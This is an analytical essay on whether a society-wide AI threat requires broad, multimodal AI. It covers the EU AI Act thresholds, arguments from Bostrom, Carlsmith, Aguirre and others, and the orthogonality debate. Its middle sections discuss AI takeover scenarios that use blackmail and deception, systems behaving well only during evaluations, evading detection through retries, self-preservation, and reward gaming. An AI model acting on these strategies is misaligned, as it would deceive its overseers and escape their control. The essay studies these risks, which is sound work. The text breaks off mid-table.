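# Does a general AI threat require broad, multimodal AI?

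## What do "general", "multimodal" and "general threat" mean?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) programs do a single job, such as ranking search results or playing chess. Others, like the models behind today's chatbots, write software, translate, answer medical questions and describe photographs. A system's generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do and how readily it learns new ones. A system is multimodal if it takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text and images.

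A common claim about AI risk is that an AI system becomes a threat to society as a whole only once it works across many domains and can perceive more than text. If both properties are preconditions, governments and developers can treat them as warning signs and worry a good deal less about specialised tools and text-only models. If the claim is wrong, they could overlook a threat from those systems. Whether it is right depends heavily on the wording, because people use "general" in at least two senses and "precondition" in at least three.

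### From chess engines to superintelligence

The second *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts, defines narrow AI as AI designed for one specific task or a few very similar ones (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). For example, the chess engine Stockfish plays far better than any human and does nothing else. Narrowness therefore describes the range of tasks a system can do, not how well it does them.

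General-purpose AI can perform a variety of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, is a general-purpose model that processes text, images and audio. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model from the system that a developer builds around it. ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. The software around a model, often called a harness or scaffolding, can also keep notes, run tools and feed the results back to the model. With enough of this software, the model becomes an agent, which pursues a goal over many steps with little human help. Two products built on the same model can therefore have very different abilities, which matters when judging how dangerous they are.

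Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a stronger notion, which Bengio and colleagues define as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, where "cognitive" excludes physical work. The AI safety writer McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, requires only that the system be as capable as humans on a wide variety of tasks, so a system could qualify while failing at many things that people do. McAleese also cites a 2014 survey of experts about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Human professions include nursing, plumbing and cooking, so this definition seems to require a body, or at least control of one. No existing system is generally recognized as AGI, and because these definitions differ so much, two people could disagree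 about whether the same system qualifies.

Superintelligence is more capable still. McAleese borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills. No such system exists. It would need both skill far above the human level and a range as wide as a human's, whereas a chess engine has only the first.

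Most systems are easy to place on this ladder, but some that matter for risk are not. AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model, predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. Many people would call it narrow, but Bengio and colleagues count it as general-purpose because users can adapt such models to various other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing cyclic peptides (small ring-shaped protein fragments). In the same work's glossary, however, they describe AI tools for biology and chemistry as "specialised" models.

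A disaster caused with a protein-design model would be evidence against the claim that large-scale danger requires generality, but only if the model counts as narrow. A definition of "general-purpose" loose enough to include AlphaFold 3 therefore makes the claim very hard to refute. The stricter definition is better for testing the claim. Under it, a model whose tasks all concern the structure of molecules is narrow, no matter how many laboratories use it.

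### Having many skills and learning new ones

"General" can describe the range of skills a system already has. A language model trained on a large part of the internet can summarise contracts, fix code and write verse, and one could in principle list what it can do. The word can also describe how quickly a system learns to do something that was not on the list, which is often what people mean when they call a colleague a generalist.

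A system could have a wide range of skills without being able to learn new ones, or the reverse. A program that bundles ten thousand expert modules, each built by hand, would have an enormous range but could not add another module itself. A program that starts with almost no skills but can master any new game from three worked examples would have a very short list of skills on its first day.

Real models have some of both kinds of generality, in proportions that are hard to measure. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, over billions or trillions of examples. After release, the weights usually stay fixed until the developer trains the model again. A developer can teach it radiology, for example, by continuing the training on a large collection of scans, but this is slow and depends on having the scans. Bengio and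 colleagues call it an "out-of-distribution failure" when a model breaks down on inputs, environments or tasks that were not in its training. A model that had a very large number of skills but often failed in this way would be general in the first sense and rather poor in the second.

For a long time, sceptics could say that language models were in exactly this position. ARC-AGI, a well-known test of the second sense, consists of small visual puzzles. The solver sees a few worked examples, infers an unfamiliar rule and then applies it. In January 2025, in a late note to the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) described the early results of OpenAI's o3 model on a key abstract reasoning test as a breakthrough that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach. He took the results to suggest that letting a model use more computing power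 on each problem may help it past earlier limits. The results show that generality in the second sense can improve fast, without anyone adding skills one at a time.

The two senses affect danger differently. Having many skills gives a system, or the person using it, many ways to do harm. If someone blocks one of those ways, learning quickly can help the system find another that nobody trained it for.

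### Modality is about kinds of data

A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text (which usually includes computer code), images, sound, video or robot movements. Generality is about the range of tasks a system can do. Commercial products are often both general and multimodal, which makes the two easy to confuse, but a system can be either one without the other.

A speech transcriber is multimodal because it turns audio into text, but it isn't general because all it does is transcribe. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was general even though it read and wrote only text. McAleese thought it was far too weak to be a major danger but granted that it could accomplish a wide variety of tasks.

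The claim about AI risk concerns perception, so the relevant modalities are the ones a model takes as input, along with what it can do with them. A program that turns a written description into a picture handles two modalities, but it takes in only text. A text-only model may still receive information about the world beyond text if another program converts a photograph into a caption or a sensor reading into a number. Whether a caption is an adequate substitute for seeing the image probably depends on the task.

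### How official texts draw the line

Bengio and colleagues define general-purpose AI by what it can do and set no exact boundary, which is reasonable in a scientific review, but lawmakers need a boundary that companies can check. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. It defines such a model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into a variety of downstream products. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping.

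The European Commission, the EU's executive, decided that it could not give a precise list of the capabilities a model must have to count as general-purpose, so it chose a proxy. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is presumed to be general-purpose if it meets two conditions. Its training must have used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs), and it must be able to generate language, as text or speech, or to produce images or video from text.

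The number comes from a recital in the Act, which suggests that models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, chiefly its weights), trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. Training compute rolls size and data into one figure, because it grows roughly in proportion to the two multiplied together. A common rule of thumb for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

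where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. With a billion parameters, 10²³ FLOP works out at about 17 trillion tokens. A model ten times larger reaches the line with a tenth of the text.

In its consultation, the Commission proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP and no condition on modalities. The final version raised the threshold to 10²³ and added the condition, according to *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* by the law firm Bird & Bird. The Commission explained that the reference models below 10²³ came from academic and non-profit groups that trained them only for research, and were not typical of what the Act should cover. The higher threshold is still low by industry standards. When the guidelines came out, the technology news site The Stack reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified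 at least 201 models above it, and another 126 that might be.

Under the EU's criterion, a general model does not have to be multimodal. Generating language is enough to meet the condition on modalities because, the Commission says, models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It adds, "No other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities." Models that generate images or video can also qualify, though the Commission acknowledges that their range is typically narrower. Its own example of a model in scope is a text-only one, trained with 10²⁴ FLOP on a broad range of writing from the internet and elsewhere.

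Training compute alone doesn't decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission also gives nine examples of models that fall outside the definition, and eight of them use the same 10²⁴ FLOP as the text model that falls inside. Models that play chess or video games or predict the weather are excluded because they don't generate language or pictures from text. A speech transcriber and a model that sings lyrics the user supplies meet both conditions but are still excluded, because each can do only that one task competently. Conversely, a model below the compute threshold counts as general-purpose if it is capable across a wide range of tasks. The Commission concedes that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and says it may use benchmarks (standardised tests) later. For now, the criterion is best understood as a quick first filter, followed by a judgement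 about which tasks the model can do.

The figures are still current. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from the end of July, gives the threshold as 10²³ FLOP and lists no change to the definition in this summer's amending regulation, the "Digital Omnibus". The European Commission's *General FAQ* stresses that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and it has had the power to impose fines since 2 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, gives 24 August as the date of the first formal requests to model providers.

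### A general threat and a hazard in one domain

A general threat is a system that could do severe harm through many routes and could adapt when one of them is blocked. A hazard in one domain harms people through a single route, or a few closely related ones. It can be just as severe. For example, a failure in the software that runs a power grid might kill a great many people, but an engineer could end the danger by finding and fixing the fault. Fixing one fault would not end a general threat, because the system could still do harm through other routes.

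The harm may come from a person who directs the system or from the system acting by itself. Bengio and colleagues call the second possibility "loss of control", meaning that one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. When a person directs the system, the threat can be general because the person adapts, even if the AI does not. For example, a determined attacker can switch from one specialised tool to another when the first stops working.

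The nearest thing in law is the AI Act's category of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The law firm Paul, Weiss quotes the Act's test, which looks for damage to people's health, security or basic rights, or to "the society as a whole", of a kind that can spread at scale. The European Commission includes loss of control over the model among these risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the category once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the entry threshold, and the Commission can also designate models below that line. (Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" differently, for harms that come from the wide use of AI across the economy, such as job losses.)

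Only a general-purpose model can fall into this category, so a weather model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would be excluded whatever harm it did. Hazards tied to a particular use, such as biometrics, hiring or critical infrastructure, fall under a separate "high-risk" heading, with obligations that Mayer Brown says will apply from December 2027. Modality is one of several criteria the Commission may weigh when it designates a model, along with others such as the number of parameters and the size of the data set. European law therefore makes generality a condition of society-wide risk and modality a contributing factor, but this reflects a decision about how to divide up regulatory work and is not evidence about what can cause a catastrophe.

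McAleese argues briefly that an AI system "might need" the "deep, cross-domain understanding" that lets humans change the world by carrying out complex long-term plans or inventing powerful technologies. This argument is background to the paper's main question, which is whether a later arrival of superintelligence would lower the total risk of human extinction and comparable disasters. To develop and deploy advanced nanotechnology, for example, an AI might have to read and understand scientific papers, plan, run experiments and interpret the results, and model how other actors, including people, will behave. If it lacked any one of these abilities, the project would stall.

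McAleese concluded in 2022 that GPT-3 and its contemporaries were not a major source of existential risk, since their understanding, generality and performance were too low. That conclusion is now out of date as a judgment of AI, but the reasoning behind it is still used. All the abilities on the list concern breadth of understanding, and none of them is sight or hearing. Running experiments might require some form of perception, or just a cooperative laboratory that sends back its results as text. The passage therefore supports the claim that a general threat requires AI that can work across domains, but gives little support to the claim that the AI must perceive more than text.

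### Three readings of "precondition"

B stands for "the system is broad", M for "it is multimodal" and T for "it is a general threat". People who say that multimodal generality is a precondition for a general threat may mean any of three things, and evidence that refutes one can have no bearing on the others.

**Strictly necessary** means that T cannot occur without both B and M. This is the natural meaning of the word. McAleese reasons this way about breadth, suggesting that current systems might not be a major source of risk because they lack one or more of the general abilities. A single counterexample would refute the claim, either a narrow system that is a general threat or a broad, text-only system that is one.

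No one has a complete general threat to examine, so the evidence has to be indirect. If a text-only system could complete every step of several different routes to severe harm, and switch routes when blocked, that would count against the reading that multimodality is necessary. It would count in favour if every plausible route included a step that required sight or hearing, and no caption, second model or hired human could substitute. That no text-only system has yet caused a catastrophe shows little, because no multimodal system has caused one either.

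The breadth of the harm an AI can do is different from the breadth of its skills. If a general threat is one that works through many routes, confusing the two would make it true by definition that a general threat requires general AI. An AI that could only break into computers would have a narrow skill, but it could do broad harm because hospitals, banks, power stations and armies all run on computers. The definition leaves open whether such an AI could adapt well enough to count as a general threat. It also leaves open whether the AI must be multimodal, since it doesn't mention kinds of data.

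The claim that B and M are **sufficient** means that any system with both is a T. Few writers defend this outright, but it is implicit whenever someone treats the arrival of a broad, multimodal model as the moment of danger. One broad, multimodal system that is not a general threat would refute it, and GPT-5 is a good candidate. It was general-purpose and multimodal, and Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities to pose a loss-of-control risk. Their judgement does not carry over to the stronger models released since, but one past case is enough. A defender could reply that GPT-5 was not broad enough, but would then have to specify how much breadth is dangerous before the claim could be tested.

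**Risk-raising.** Other things equal, B and M make a system more likely to become a general threat, or would make it a worse one. Bengio and colleagues define a risk factor as a property or condition that can increase the likelihood or severity of harm, and give poor cybersecurity as an example. Harm can still occur without a given risk factor, so a dangerous text-only model would be consistent with this reading.

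But the risk-raising reading is much harder to test. Broad multimodal models also tend to have the most training compute and the best harnesses, so a simple comparison of dangerous and harmless systems would attribute effects of scale to breadth and vision. A fair test would hold everything else fixed, for example by giving the same model the same hazardous tasks and tools with and without image input. If the version without images did just as well across a good range of tasks, that would count against the claim that multimodality raises risk. For systems that assist people, evaluators can run what Bengio and colleagues call an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. They could then repeat the study with a narrower model.

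Greater generality could even reduce the risk. McAleese suggests that as AI improves, models may understand instructions better and become more robust and more general, and counts all of these as good for safety. A narrow system that misreads an order because it knows nothing outside its field is dangerous in a way that a broader one might not be. Anyone who argues that generality raises the risk has to show that the danger from a system's extra reach outweighs the benefit of its better understanding. That balance may well differ between a system that someone is misusing and one that is no longer under human control.

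## Why would breadth across domains turn a tool into a threat?

Four arguments connect breadth with danger. One is McAleese's point about nanotechnology, that a project stalls if the AI behind it lacks any one of the necessary abilities. The others are that a broad system can change its method when someone blocks it, that a system needs wide knowledge to understand people and its own position among them, and that a system with enough research ability can acquire the skills it lacks. These arguments support different conclusions; the last, for example, counts against the idea that breadth has to come first.

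### Large plans need many skills

Suppose that severely harming a whole society takes a plan with many stages, that the stages require different skills, and that the plan fails if any stage fails. Then a system with a serious gap in those skills will fail, however good it is at everything else, unless somebody fills the gap.

A made-up example shows how strong the effect is. A plan has six stages, and success at one has no bearing on success at another. The chance of completing the plan is then the product of the chances at each stage:

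P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

A broad but unremarkable system with a 0.8 chance of success at each of six stages completes the plan 26% of the time. A specialist with a 0.99 chance at one stage and 0.05 at the other five completes it about three times in ten million. Making the specialist perfect at its best stage would raise its chance of completing the plan by about 1% in relative terms, while going from 0.05 to 0.10 at any one of the weak stages would double it.

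If people handle the five weak stages, with a 0.7 chance of success at each, they and the specialist complete the plan 17% of the time. The team has all the skills the plan requires, even though the specialist is no broader than before.

How much the tool contributes to misuse depends on what its users could already do. If they also had a 0.7 chance of completing the sixth stage themselves, their chance of completing the whole plan without AI was 12%, and the tool adds five percentage points. If their chance at that stage was only 0.05, they started below 1%, and the tool makes them twenty times as likely to succeed. A narrow tool is therefore most dangerous in the hands of people who lack only the skill it provides. An evaluator who tested the tool alone would find that it almost never completes the plan, and could badly underrate the danger.

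Breadth matters more for people who lack most of the skills. A novice with a 0.3 chance of success at every stage would complete the plan 0.07% of the time. The specialist tool raises this to 0.24%, which is still negligible, but handing all six stages to the broad system raises it to 26%. A broad tool therefore enlarges the group of people who could do serious harm, while a narrow one mainly helps the few who were already close to being able to do it.

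Real plans usually allow more than one try. If a system can make k independent attempts at a stage, its chance of getting through is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so three attempts raise a chance of 0.8 to 0.992. But someone may notice a failure and end the plan. If this happens with probability d after each failure, and the system can otherwise retry without limit, its chance of eventually passing the stage is p / (p + d(1 − p)). With d at 10%, the results are as follows.

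| Who carries out the plan | One try per stage | Three tries per stage | Unlimited tries, 10% risk of discovery per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad system, 0.8 at every stage | 26% | 95% | 86% |
| Specialist alone | 0.00003% | 0.006% | 0.5% |
| Specialist, with people at 0.7 | 17% | 87% | 81% |

If failed attempts had no consequences and nobody was watching, even the specialist would have a 67% chance of success with fifty attempts per stage. When retries are possible, breadth helps because the system fails less often, which gives defenders fewer chances to catch it. Retrying also depends on the system being able to tell when it has failed. Some stages may allow only one attempt, because a failed deception puts the target on guard.

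The example's least reliable assumption is that the stages are independent. Stages can share a cause of failure, such as a mistaken belief that spoils every later decision. In the extreme case, where all six stages succeed or fail together, the broad system completes the plan 80% of the time instead of 26%. But however the stages are correlated, the plan can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely stage, so the specialist alone can't do better than 5% on a single try.

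Correlation between attempts has the opposite effect. If "0.8" means that the system always solves four-fifths of problems and never solves the rest, retrying doesn't help, and the 95% in the table falls back to 26%. Correlation affects a mixed team less, because a person may well succeed where the software keeps failing. If a developer cuts off access to the broad model, all six stages also stop at once, whereas a team that loses access to one of its models loses only one stage.

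The argument therefore shows only that whoever carries out a large plan needs breadth, not that the AI does. An AI acting on its own must either have that breadth or get people to supply it. In a takeover scenario that Bostrom borrows from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a superintelligence does the scientific design and uses payment, blackmail or deception to get a stranger to do the lab work. Bostrom observes that only the scientific steps require more than human intelligence. The AI would still need some skill with people, but that skill could be far from superhuman.

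### Switching routes when one is blocked

A general threat can, by definition, switch to another route when defenders block one. According to the argument for breadth, these routes require different skills and defenders cannot close them all at once, so a system with more skills has more routes left. If each of five routes has an independent 10% chance of success, a system that can try them all has a 41% chance of succeeding by at least one. The gain shrinks if a single defence, such as disconnecting the system, closes every route.

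In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes a related argument. He contrasts AI that seeks power with a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or resist the clean-up. An agent that understands strategy and whose goals conflict with ours would work against the people trying to stop it. A system that does not seek power can still do a lot of harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it will not resist when people intervene. Carlsmith finds it much harder to see why people would fail to contain such a system before the harm became existential.

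However, this contrast is between agents and passive things, and a narrow system can be an agent. A chess engine finds another line of attack whenever its opponent blocks one, but only within the game. Goal pursuit and breadth are each of little use to an attacker without the other, because pursuing a goal makes a system look for alternatives and breadth determines how many it can find.

Switching also requires the system to notice that its problem has changed, so a long list of skills is not quite enough. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They call this moving between "frames". It is close to the ability to handle tasks a system was not trained on,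 so the argument about switching depends on that kind of generality at least as much as on having many existing skills.

### Understanding people and one's own situation

A system that people are trying to control must predict what they will do. It needs to know, for example, who can switch it off, what would alarm people, and what they would accept in exchange for help. These predictions draw on psychology, law, business, computing and much everyday knowledge. Without this knowledge, even a very capable system might make mistakes as soon as people resisted it.

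Carlsmith calls the relevant ability "strategic awareness". The models of the world that a system uses in planning must be broad and accurate enough to predict the effects of gaining or losing power over people and the environment. As a rough test, the system should be able to predict what would happen if it resisted a shutdown about as well as a person could. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, fails this test because it models only the game. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars fail it too.

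*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) discusses a narrower condition than Carlsmith's, called "situational awareness", which means that a system knows it is an AI and knows whether it is in training or in use. This could matter a great deal for safety testing. Carlsmith points out that a system with bad goals might have a reason to behave well during an evaluation, whereas planes and rockets never try to look safer than they are.

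However, a system can beat a test without understanding anything about it. Carlsmith quotes an account of an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to limit how fast simulated organisms reproduced. After each mutation, Ofria's program measured the mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to perform the relevant tasks only some of the time, so some of them got through. These extremely narrow organisms needed many generations of selection against the same procedure, whereas a system with wide knowledge might recognise an unfamiliar test the first time it encountered one.

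This argument requires broad knowledge, but not broad skill. A system could understand companies, governments and its own operators well and still be useless at most jobs. Models trained on a large part of the internet can meet this requirement much more easily than AlphaGo could, because people have written at length about all these subjects, including how AI is tested. Carlsmith's remaining condition is that the system must use this knowledge in making its plans, not just produce it on request.

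### Research ability as a source of other abilities

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument depends only on the machine's skill at designing machines. A system that was superb at AI research but poor at diplomacy could start the same process and develop diplomatic skill later.

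Bostrom develops this idea in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, distinguishing what a system can do now from what it could eventually learn or build, its "indirect reach". *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives the example of an AI that uses its strong AI research skills to give itself social skills. If that can happen, a narrow system may be the start of a general threat, and a regulator who waited for breadth would notice the threat late.

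AI research may not be a narrow skill. Bostrom suspects that building a machine with any one of the strategically important abilities is as hard as building a fully general one. He thinks a specialised engineering AI is conceivable, but that it might need a wide range of faculties to understand what its users want, handle unexpected faults and obtain materials. If AI research also requires such breadth, a system good enough at it to broaden itself would already be broad.

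Improvement in one skill may also not carry over to another. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, discusses this in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to a critic of Bostrom. MIRI accepts that intelligence is a profile of many abilities, and that even "programming ability" may break down into parts, such as searching for candidate code and testing it. But MIRI thinks the concern does not depend on every gain in programming producing an equal gain in self-improvement. That is reasonable, but only experiments can settle how much of the gain carries over. In practice, a model whose weights stay fixed after release also does not become broader by doing research, however good the research is, until somebody (or the model itself, if it has the access) trains a new version.

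### Which conditions for a threat require generality?

Bostrom, Carlsmith and the physicist Anthony Aguirre have each listed the properties that would make an AI system dangerous on the largest scale. Generality has a different place in each list.

Bostrom names six "cognitive superpowers": intelligence amplification (improving AI, including itself), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system has one of these superpowers if it is good enough at that task, so it doesn't need to be general. Only a full superintelligence has all six, because superintelligence is defined as covering virtually every domain. But Bostrom claims that a system with certain subsets, such as strategizing and social manipulation, could use them to obtain the rest.

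Carlsmith requires three properties: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at "some set of tasks" that bring significant power, such as science, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. It does agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans towards an objective. Carlsmith deliberately sets the capability threshold below AGI and superintelligence. He chose conditions that are closer to necessary than to sufficient, and he doubts that any capability threshold is both. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he put it at more than 10%.

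Carlsmith also considers keeping each system's skills as narrow as possible. He thinks that a system skilled at a particular kind of research, but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or strategy, would be much less dangerous than a broadly skilled one and about as useful for curing cancer. But specialised systems with all three properties could still be very dangerous, he adds, for instance by breaking into computers and copying themselves. On his account, then, breadth of skill raises the risk but is not strictly necessary for it. The philosopher Leonard Dung similarly suggests, in a footnote to *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, that superiority in some strategically important domains might be enough to overpower humanity.

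*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as the combination of three properties at high levels: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (range and the capacity to adapt), and intelligence (skill at mental work). Aguirre argues that people are so effective because they combine all three, and that society should build "Tool AI" that avoids the combination. He would hold developers strictly liable for harm if their systems have all three properties, and give developers of more limited systems some protection from strict liability.

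| Condition | Does it require generality? |
|---|---|
| Bostrom: any one superpower | No, though building one may be as hard as building general AI |
| Bostrom: superintelligence | Yes, by definition |
| Carlsmith: advanced capability | No, a few powerful skills are enough |
| Carlsmith: agentic planning | No, AlphaGo qualifies |
| Carlsmith: strategic awareness | Broad knowledge, but not broad skill |
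| Aguirre: autonomy | No |
| Aguirre: generality | Yes |
| Aguirre: intelligence | No, a system can be highly competent within a narrow field |

Aguirre's intersection fits loss of control better than misuse. One of the dangers he lists is that AI will spread the ability to create weapons of mass destruction. A broad and highly competent system could contribute to that without any autonomy, since its users would direct it. Aguirre grants that tools carry risks but maintains that society can govern them as it governs other powerful technologies. That may be right, but it is a judgement about institutions and doesn't follow from the definition of AGI.

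None of the three lists mentions sight, hearing or any other kind of input. Some of the listed tasks might need perception, but all three writers define the danger by what a system knows and can do.

### Would a broad enough mind question its own goals?

Breadth might also make AI safer, if any system that was broad enough to threaten humanity was also broad enough to see that it should not. Müller and Cannon reach something like this conclusion by way of logic. They reconstruct the standard case for existential risk as an argument with two premises:

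1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.)

The supposed conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think the argument is invalid because "intelligence" changes meaning between them. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the kind humans have and more of it, and in the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end.

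Müller and Cannon then consider using only the instrumental meaning of intelligence throughout. A chess program has plenty of instrumental intelligence but knows nothing about the rest of the world, so it threatens nobody. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro has imagined a chess computer that becomes dangerous because it realises that it would win more games if it had more computing power and nobody could switch it off. But that computer is reasoning about things beyond the chessboard. Müller and Cannon ask why a computer that can do that wouldn't also consider whether winning at chess is worth so much.

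Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary Go program with instrumental superintelligence. According to the standard story, it could think that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find this distinction arbitrary. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom uses three conceptions of intelligence, not two.

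The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent system could reflect on its final goal, the thing it pursues for its own sake, but it could only judge other goals by the one it already has. A system whose final goal is to make paperclips would choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, and that would nearly always be its present one. The exceptions are odd bargains, such as a stronger AI offering it a huge number of paperclips if it agrees to change its goal.

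Häggström responds to the AlphaGo+++ example by arguing that "accessible" is ambiguous. The program can consider the idea that killing everyone has negative utility, just as it can consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but it rejects both as false. To a program that values only winning at Go, "negative utility" means winning fewer games, and killing everyone need not have that effect.

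Häggström allows that a superintelligence would drop a bad goal in one case, where objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels such an agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it, but admits that his own defence is slightly circular because it assumes that a stable final goal is possible.

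Dung thinks that even this way out is more limited than it looks. If moral judgement necessarily brings motivation, as some philosophers hold, then a machine that said "killing is wrong" and went on killing would show only that its moral judgement was insincere, which would not help its victims. Dung adds that developers already train systems to be very good at maximising almost any reward, including pointless ones like a high score earned by moving in circles. He leaves open whether this would hold for a system that could do many kinds of complex tasks in the real world.

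Häggström and Dung have the stronger logical argument, because a system can consider a wider range of means without having to revise its ends. The weak point is the assumption that an advanced AI will have one stable final goal. This assumption fits a program trained to win games, but it is less obviously true of a model trained on billions of pages of human writing.

The exchange supports the case for breadth, since both sides agree that a Go program confined to its board is not a threat. Both papers quote a definition of intelligence from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which refers to achieving goals "in a wide range of environments". Even instrumental intelligence is quite general under that definition. Müller and Cannon themselves expect that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, perhaps a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly.

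### Is AGI an illusion?

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech who took no part in the exchange above, rejects the whole concept of AGI. He argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that AGI is an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". He alleges three fallacies: that a machine's intelligence can be general without limit, that machines will have goals and a drive for self-preservation as living things do, and that superior intelligence brings unlimited power over physical resources and institutions.

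The arguments for breadth do not depend on limitless generality. The broad system in the six-stage example fails a fifth of the time at everything it does, and Carlsmith's conditions fall short of AGI. Many people who use the term AGI set a human standard. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, describes a commentary in *Nature* whose authors conclude that AGI has already arrived, because language models show enough breadth and depth when judged as people judge one another. Salvaggio is unconvinced, but a standard that ordinary humans meet is clearly not limitless. Mueller's objection does apply to writers who treat a superintelligence as able to do anything.

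The standard argument about goals derives self-preservation from planning, not from a survival instinct. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so it has to stay switched on to do its job. Carlsmith requires only that a system behave enough like a planner that people can predict what it does by treating it as one, and several game-playing programs already meet that standard. Trained systems can also pursue the wrong objective without any humanlike desire. Developers rewarded a program in a boat-racing game for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Mueller's warning still has some merit, because it is easy to read too much into such behaviour. Carlsmith himself lists confused ideas about agency among the most likely ways this kind of argument could mislead.

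The charge about power is the strongest of the three. Being clever doesn't confer control over factories, armies or courts. Carlsmith gives a good example against his own side: chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they never controlled what happened to mice. He adds that an uneducated human alone in the wild would often do worse than a chimpanzee. The best reply is that a threat does not require unlimited power. An AI could turn intelligence into influence through money, computer networks and persuadable people, as ambitious humans do all the time. But each of these adds steps to the plan, and each step could fail or be discovered. Mueller is right that breadth alone doesn't guarantee any particular amount of power.

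### Generality without goals or autonomy

Suppose a model could answer expert questions in every field but did nothing else. If someone asked it for a plan to take over a company, it would write an excellent one and stop. Carlsmith would not count it as an agentic planner, because it does not write the plan to advance an objective of its own. It has no reason to hide its abilities, copy itself or resist being switched off, and when a plan fails, it does not try again unless somebody asks. In Aguirre's terms, it has generality and intelligence without autonomy. Such a model could hardly escape human control by itself, however many fields it covers.

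The time span of a system's goals also matters. Carlsmith explains that a system with only short-term objectives has less reason to deceive people or gather resources, because the benefits of doing so come later. A very broad assistant with no goals beyond its current task might therefore be safer than a narrower system with a ten-year objective. But Carlsmith warns that a very capable system could do a lot of harm even in a short time.

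These missing ingredients can come from outside the model. A malicious user supplies the goal and the persistence, so a broad system can be misused even if it has no goals of its own. A developer can supply autonomy by adding a harness. Carlsmith expects strong commercial pressure to do this, because people will want AI systems that can pursue long-term aims, such as running factories and managing scientific experiments, without constant supervision.

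## Can a system be a large-scale danger without being general?

A broad model with no goals of its own is general but not much of a threat by itself. The opposite case would be a system that can do only one thing and is still dangerous on a large scale. When people call an AI danger "narrow", they may mean that the system is narrow or only that the harm is. Most of the striking cases from 2026 involve narrow harm from a general system.

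OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, provides a usable measure of "large-scale". It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Nobody has shown that any system in the table below has done that much harm, so the cases are evidence about what such systems could do.

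The columns count domains by the route a system could use, so hacking is one domain no matter who the victims are.

| | Danger in one domain | Danger in many domains |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow system | A drug-design model that researchers redirected towards toxic molecules; tools that predict how viruses mutate | Ranking and surveillance systems that together weaken a society |
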